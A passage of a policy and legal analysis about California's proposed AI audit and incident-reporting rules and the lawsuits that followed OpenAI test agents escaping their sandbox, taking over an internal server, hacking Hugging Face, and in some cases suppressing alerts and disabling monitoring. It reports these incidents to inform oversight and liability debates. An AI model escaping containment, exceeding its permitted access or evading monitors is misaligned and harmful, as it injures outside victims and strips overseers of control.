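Verifiers based at OpenAI would have had a better chance if they saw alerts as they came in. Newsom's order asks about "periodic audits and evaluations", which wouldn't necessarily give verifiers that access. The verifiers would also have had to disagree with the staff on call, who saw no need to stop the test on 27 June. An outsider might have done so, having less reason to worry about finishing a test on time. Without the power to stop the test, though, a verifier could only have argued with OpenAI's managers.

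Audits look more promising for Anthropic's incidents. An auditor could have found the open internet connection by trying to load a web page from one of the test machines. The transcripts of the April attacks sat in Anthropic's records for about three months, so even a quarterly review might have found them if the auditor had read more than a small sample.

But an auditor who started from Anthropic's own list of risks could have overlooked tests run by contractors, as Anthropic did. The law would need to let auditors choose what to examine. METR and Redwood's investigators could do so only within the limits OpenAI had set.

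### What a report to the state would have changed

Had the law counted each of OpenAI's warnings as a reportable loss of control, the deadlines under SB 53's 15-day rule and SB 1047's 72-hour rule would have been these:

| What OpenAI's staff noticed | 15-day deadline | 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An agent using the message board and going online, late May | Mid-June at the latest | Early June at the latest |
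| Scanning by ExploitGym agents, 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| The takeover of Artifactory, 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |

Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Under the 15-day rule, only the May sighting would have had to be reported before then. OpenAI could have reported the June alert as late as 12 July and still met the deadline.

Even an early report might not have led the state to act. OpenAI could have reported in May that an agent had left notes on an internal file server and used the server to get online. But that would have given an official at the Office of Emergency Services little reason to expect an attack, and the official had no emergency power to order a shutdown.

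The reporting duty would probably have done more good inside OpenAI. Someone would have had to decide whether the sighting had to be reported, and that question tends to reach lawyers and executives. If the company's leaders had approved a report about the message board in June, they would have known about the board on 5 July, when they had to decide whether wiping and rebuilding Artifactory was enough.

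A quick warning from the state that agents were getting out of tests might also have helped other companies. Anthropic could have searched its records without waiting for OpenAI's public disclosure, and told the victims sooner. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so California would need to change more than its definition to share such warnings.

It is uncertain whether the May sighting would count under a new definition. Newsom asked for one that covers the incidents in the news, which were attacks on other organisations. A definition limited to such attacks would have covered the Hugging Face hack, but only after it happened, and would have left out the earlier near miss.

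A very broad definition would bring the state more reports than it could handle, because agents often try things they shouldn't, mostly without doing harm. Lawmakers could instead require a report only once a member of staff knows that an agent has got onto the internet without permission or obtained administrator rights outside its sandbox. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had perhaps a handful of reports to make by July, all of them useful. How to sort incoming incident information is one of the choices that will shape California's handling of AI risk for years, according to the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote.

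No reporting rule would have helped with Anthropic's incidents before the company found them. The reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly has less to report than one that monitors them well. This is a good reason to pair a reporting duty with audits or a minimum standard of monitoring.

### Can auditors be independent?

SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient with a client. In June, Anthropic published a proposal for mandatory outside evaluation, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. Anthropic suggested using government money or a pooled fund so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer.

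Outside evaluators can be under pressure even when a developer isn't paying them. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies. They knew their report might give developers a reason not to invite outsiders in after a serious incident. They say this "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Other evaluators who rely on invitations are probably under the same pressure.

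This is one of the best arguments for compulsory audits, because a company that has to admit auditors can't respond to criticism by keeping them out. It could still hire a more lenient auditor the following year, unless the state assigned auditors or limited how often a company may change them.

People embedded with a company's staff for months may start to see things as the staff do. SB 813 already requires the agency to consider whether a verification organisation has any operational or management dependence on the company it assesses. Lawmakers could also require individual verifiers to move on after a fixed time.

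### Cost and secrecy

The METR and Redwood investigation gives a rough idea of what an outside audit would cost. It used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, not counting the investigators' time, to study agents' activity mostly from a single week. A continuous audit of everything a frontier developer runs would cost far more. But $400,000 is less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue above which SB 53's main duties apply. The expense would be harder to justify for small companies, which the November proposals could also affect because the baseline standards would apply to all AI developers.

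The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both audit bills. According to Xinhua, it argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Companies could end up paying for several audits of the same thing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing standards and accept audits that a company has already had done for similar rules. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for compulsory national requirements.

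Developers also worry about their secrets, because an embedded verifier might see unreleased models, training methods and unfixed software flaws. Anthropic's proposal would forbid evaluators to copy, keep or disclose confidential details such as a model's design, but would otherwise leave them largely free to publish, including about how the company had treated them. That would restrict the company more than OpenAI's terms for METR and Redwood, which let OpenAI remove anything that wasn't already public.

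Auditors would have to keep what they learn safe from AI agents as well as competitors, because their archives would be full of the kind of test records that OpenAI's agents went looking for at Hugging Face.

### A small profession

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, calling the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and saying it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. They had an interest in avoiding audits, but the shortage is real. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) describes California as still struggling with conflicts of interest and with how to audit a technology that people can use for almost anything.

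The jobs that contributors to the Carnegie report have since taken show how small the field is. One author has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports. None of these moves is improper, but they mean that the state will be looking for independent experts among people who may soon work, or have already worked, for the companies they assess.

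Specialists make mistakes too, as the incidents in tests by Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute show, so hiring them doesn't guarantee good containment. A second group of specialists may still notice what the first missed.

Supporters of audits could reply that few people train as AI auditors because the job hardly exists, and that a legal duty would create demand for them. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators, so there are already some people to draw on. SB 813 also directs the agency to set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Phasing in the duty, starting with the largest developers, would make better use of scarce auditors than applying it to everyone at once.

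The 2029 ban on unregistered auditors could make the shortage worse if registration is slow. It probably wouldn't stop investigations like METR and Redwood's, because METR and Redwood were studying how agents behaved, not whether OpenAI's internal controls complied with state law.

### Audits on paper

An auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan without judging whether the plan was any good. California's definition of a covered audit makes this easy, because it is tied to compliance with state law, and SB 53 lets companies decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks. A compliance auditor might have confirmed that OpenAI had tested its sandbox, as the company says it had, and recorded a pass without examining whether the testing was adequate.

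Compliance checks would still be useful, if only to establish whether companies are following SB 53. Illinois's law also requires auditors to assess a developer's internal controls in detail, and that requirement is harder to satisfy with a well-written document.

An auditor would have to test the controls directly to catch the next escape. The auditor could give a capable, closely monitored agent a task it can't complete in the sandbox and see where it goes, or send the company's staff a realistic alert and check who is told about it. The November proposals could support tests like these if the state set baseline standards for what a company's safeguards achieve rather than for which documents it keeps.

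## Who is legally answerable for the Hugging Face hack?

OpenAI built the agents, ran them and was supposed to contain them, so it is the obvious party to hold responsible. But courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law. Anti-hacking laws usually apply to people who knowingly break into a computer, and no human at OpenAI sent the agents to Hugging Face.

In September an advocacy group sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under California's anti-hacking law. In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court, alleging that OpenAI's testing endangered the public and that the company misled people about it. Bonta probably has the easier case because he doesn't need to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in.

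### The advocates' suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit working with the law firm Gerstein Harrow, filed its complaint on 29 September against OpenAI's for-profit company and the foundation that controls it. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's view that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

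LASST relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant" (a legal category that includes viruses), according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Section 502 lets the owner of a hacked computer or stolen data sue for damages, but LASST owns neither. It therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which private plaintiffs can use against unlawful or unfair business practices that have cost them money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the hack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court counted diverted staff time as such a loss in the California Medical Association's case against the insurer Aetna.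 OpenAI could still argue that briefing people about AI accidents is LASST's normal work.

LASST also argues that OpenAI acted unfairly by leaving outsiders to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST can still rely on this argument if the hacking claim fails.

The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents. It is also asking for its legal fees, but not for damages. OpenAI called the hack a serious incident but said the suit was "completely without merit".

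LASST took much of its account of events from the two reports of 26 August, but it alleges more about what OpenAI knew. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents "were running amok". The August reports show that some staff had seen agents going online and taking over a server, but not that anyone knew how many agents were involved or that they were attacking Hugging Face.

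### The attorney general's suit

California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal bases: the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision. A public nuisance is a harmful condition that affects a whole community or a large number of people. The page doesn't list SB 53, although Bonta is the only official who can sue for penalties under that law.

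California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and gave the public false assurances about monitoring and secure sandboxes. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

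Some of the allegations concern incidents other than the hack. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists cases involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, and reports that some agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses. In an earlier update on the hack, OpenAI had counted only four accounts on outside services, plus a few linked to other tests.

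According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but this doesn't match the published accounts. An alert on OpenAI's own systems had already led it to start stopping its agents on 19 July, before Hugging Face's evidence helped it identify them as the attackers. This correction doesn't help OpenAI much, since it means the company knew about a loss of control before Hugging Face provided that evidence.

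Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the risky ones, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting each person the company misled could produce a far larger total. The profits may be hard to calculate because OpenAI never sold the model that did most of the hacking.

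OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. Bonta, however, complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

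Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar incidents, as Anthropic's disclosures show. Those incidents could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But if every major lab had identified the problem, it will be harder for OpenAI to argue that the hack was unforeseeable.

Both suits appear to be at an early stage. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) quotes a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta was still explaining why he had sued.

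A third suit also uses the hack as evidence but targets the whole industry. On 12 November, four nonprofits, whose counsel include lawyers from LASST and Gerstein Harrow, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the hack, then turns to other incidents, such as a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

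### Did OpenAI "knowingly" hack anyone?

The word "knowingly" protects people who get into a computer by accident. Lawmakers wrote statutes like section 502 to deal with human hackers, who normally know what they are doing. The main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also generally requires knowing or intentional access.

OpenAI can be a defendant, but its agents can't, even though many of them wrote in July that the attack was outside their task. Unlike those agents, OpenAI's staff didn't know about the attack. On 17 July the company asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, which is hard to explain if anyone in charge knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

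To close this gap, LASST alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

The first argument would be straightforward if the agents were employees. Courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs, and can hold it liable even when an employee breaks the rules. But in law an "agent" is a person or organisation acting on someone else's behalf, and OpenAI's software doesn't become one just because engineers call it an agent. A judge would have to decide whether a model's written reasoning can count as knowledge and, if so, whether it counts as OpenAI's knowledge.

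LASST also cites AB 316, a California law in force since January that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST must still prove its own case. OpenAI could avoid the banned defence by arguing instead that none of its people knew. It could also point out that the law concerns harm "to the plaintiff". LASST's own loss was staff time, not the data and credentials that Hugging Face lost.

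Wilful blindness is probably the more promising argument. Courts generally use the term for people who strongly suspect something and deliberately avoid confirming it. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards or monitors, and its staff let testing continue after the warnings in May, June and early July.

OpenAI could reply that its staff investigated each alert they recognised, revoked credentials and rebuilt Artifactory, which they would not have done if they were trying to avoid finding out. It could add that the June warning concerned its own network, and that suspecting an agent might get out is different from knowing that it is inside Hugging Face. KQED pointed out in July that the models had been told to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. These are good answers to a charge of knowing access, but they would be much less convincing against a charge of carelessness.

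Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. LASST needs to show that OpenAI ignored the signs to prove wilful blindness, but for a nuisance claim it may be enough that OpenAI missed them while knowing its testing was dangerous. In 2017, for instance, a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous, whether or not they knew which children it would poison.

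OpenAI can still contest the nuisance claim. Its agents caused proven harm to only a limited number of organisations, and a risk to everyone with an internet connection is less concrete than lead paint in people's homes. OpenAI has also locked away Internal Model 1 and tightened its tests, so it could argue that the danger has passed. Bonta's best replies are the 80 other incidents and OpenAI's October disclosure, reported by Boone, that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

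The simplest claim may be that OpenAI misled the public. Bonta can compare what the company said about monitoring its models with its later admission that its monitors didn't cover these tests. The outcome will depend on exactly what OpenAI promised and to whom, not on any knowledge attributed to the agents.

### Hugging Face and the other investigators

Hugging Face could bring a stronger case than LASST because it owned the servers. It could seek damages under section 502, although it would face the same argument about whether OpenAI knew of the attack. It could also sue for negligence, which would require showing that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, but not that it knew of the attack. AB 316 would be more useful in a negligence case because OpenAI couldn't defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own.

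Hugging Face had not sued when LASST filed its case. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group went ahead because Hugging Face, the "obvious potential plaintiff", wasn't acting, which he attributed to "structural reasons". He may have meant that the company depends on good relations with AI developers, including OpenAI, which keeps data on Hugging Face's site. Hugging Face has publicly demanded openness and computing power for cyber defence, not compensation. It still has time to sue, because section 502 allows three years.

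Officials in other states acted before Bonta did. In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the hack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). The letter from the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) refers to a single "agent" because OpenAI had not yet disclosed that hundreds took part. The states also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the hack, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports.

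On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's office (2026) announced a subpoena in its investigation of whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws. Florida's request for an injunction against new models came in a suit the state filed in June, before the hack.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny mentions the inquiry but doesn't connect it with the hack.

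The California suits are civil cases, but Section 502 is also a criminal law, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement in July. A prosecutor would have to prove knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt, which looks very difficult on the published evidence.

### Can lawsuits make developers careful?

Whitmer told Axios he hopes an injunction will push OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop models. The general argument for liability is that a company that must pay for the damage its agents do will look for the cheapest way to prevent it. OpenAI's engineers know far more about their sandboxes than state officials do. A fixed rule might require a safeguard that is useless a year later, but the threat of a lawsuit applies to whatever goes wrong.

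But that threat only works if the victim finds out who caused the damage and somebody then sues. Hugging Face couldn't identify its intruders, and the first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed theirs. An auditor with access to a developer's records doesn't have to wait for a victim to complain.

The size of the penalty matters too. A fine of a few hundred thousand dollars wouldn't change the behaviour of a company of OpenAI's size, which is one reason SB 1047 tied penalties to the cost of training a model. But an AI disaster could cause more damage than any company could pay for. Shutdown rules and audits are more useful against that kind of harm because they apply before it happens.

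When liability depends on what a developer knew, the developer can benefit from not looking for problems, as it can under a reporting duty. If OpenAI had monitored ExploitGym properly and then let it continue, LASST would have had a much stronger case. Compulsory monitoring or outside audits would remove that advantage and leave a record of which warnings the company received.

The order LASST wants has a similar weakness. A judge could punish OpenAI for contempt of court if it broke the order, but the wording forbids only "knowingly" accessing other people's computers. After another accident like July's, the two sides could have the same argument again. An order in Bonta's case could avoid this by requiring specific safeguards, such as live monitoring of every hacking test. Such an order would work much like a shutdown or audit rule that applied to only one company.

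Lawsuits can also discourage companies from being open. LASST built its case largely on reports that OpenAI had published or made possible, so the next company's lawyers may well advise it to publish less. A court can force a company to hand over documents, but that can take years. A duty to report incidents promptly would get the basic facts to the state whether or not anyone sued.
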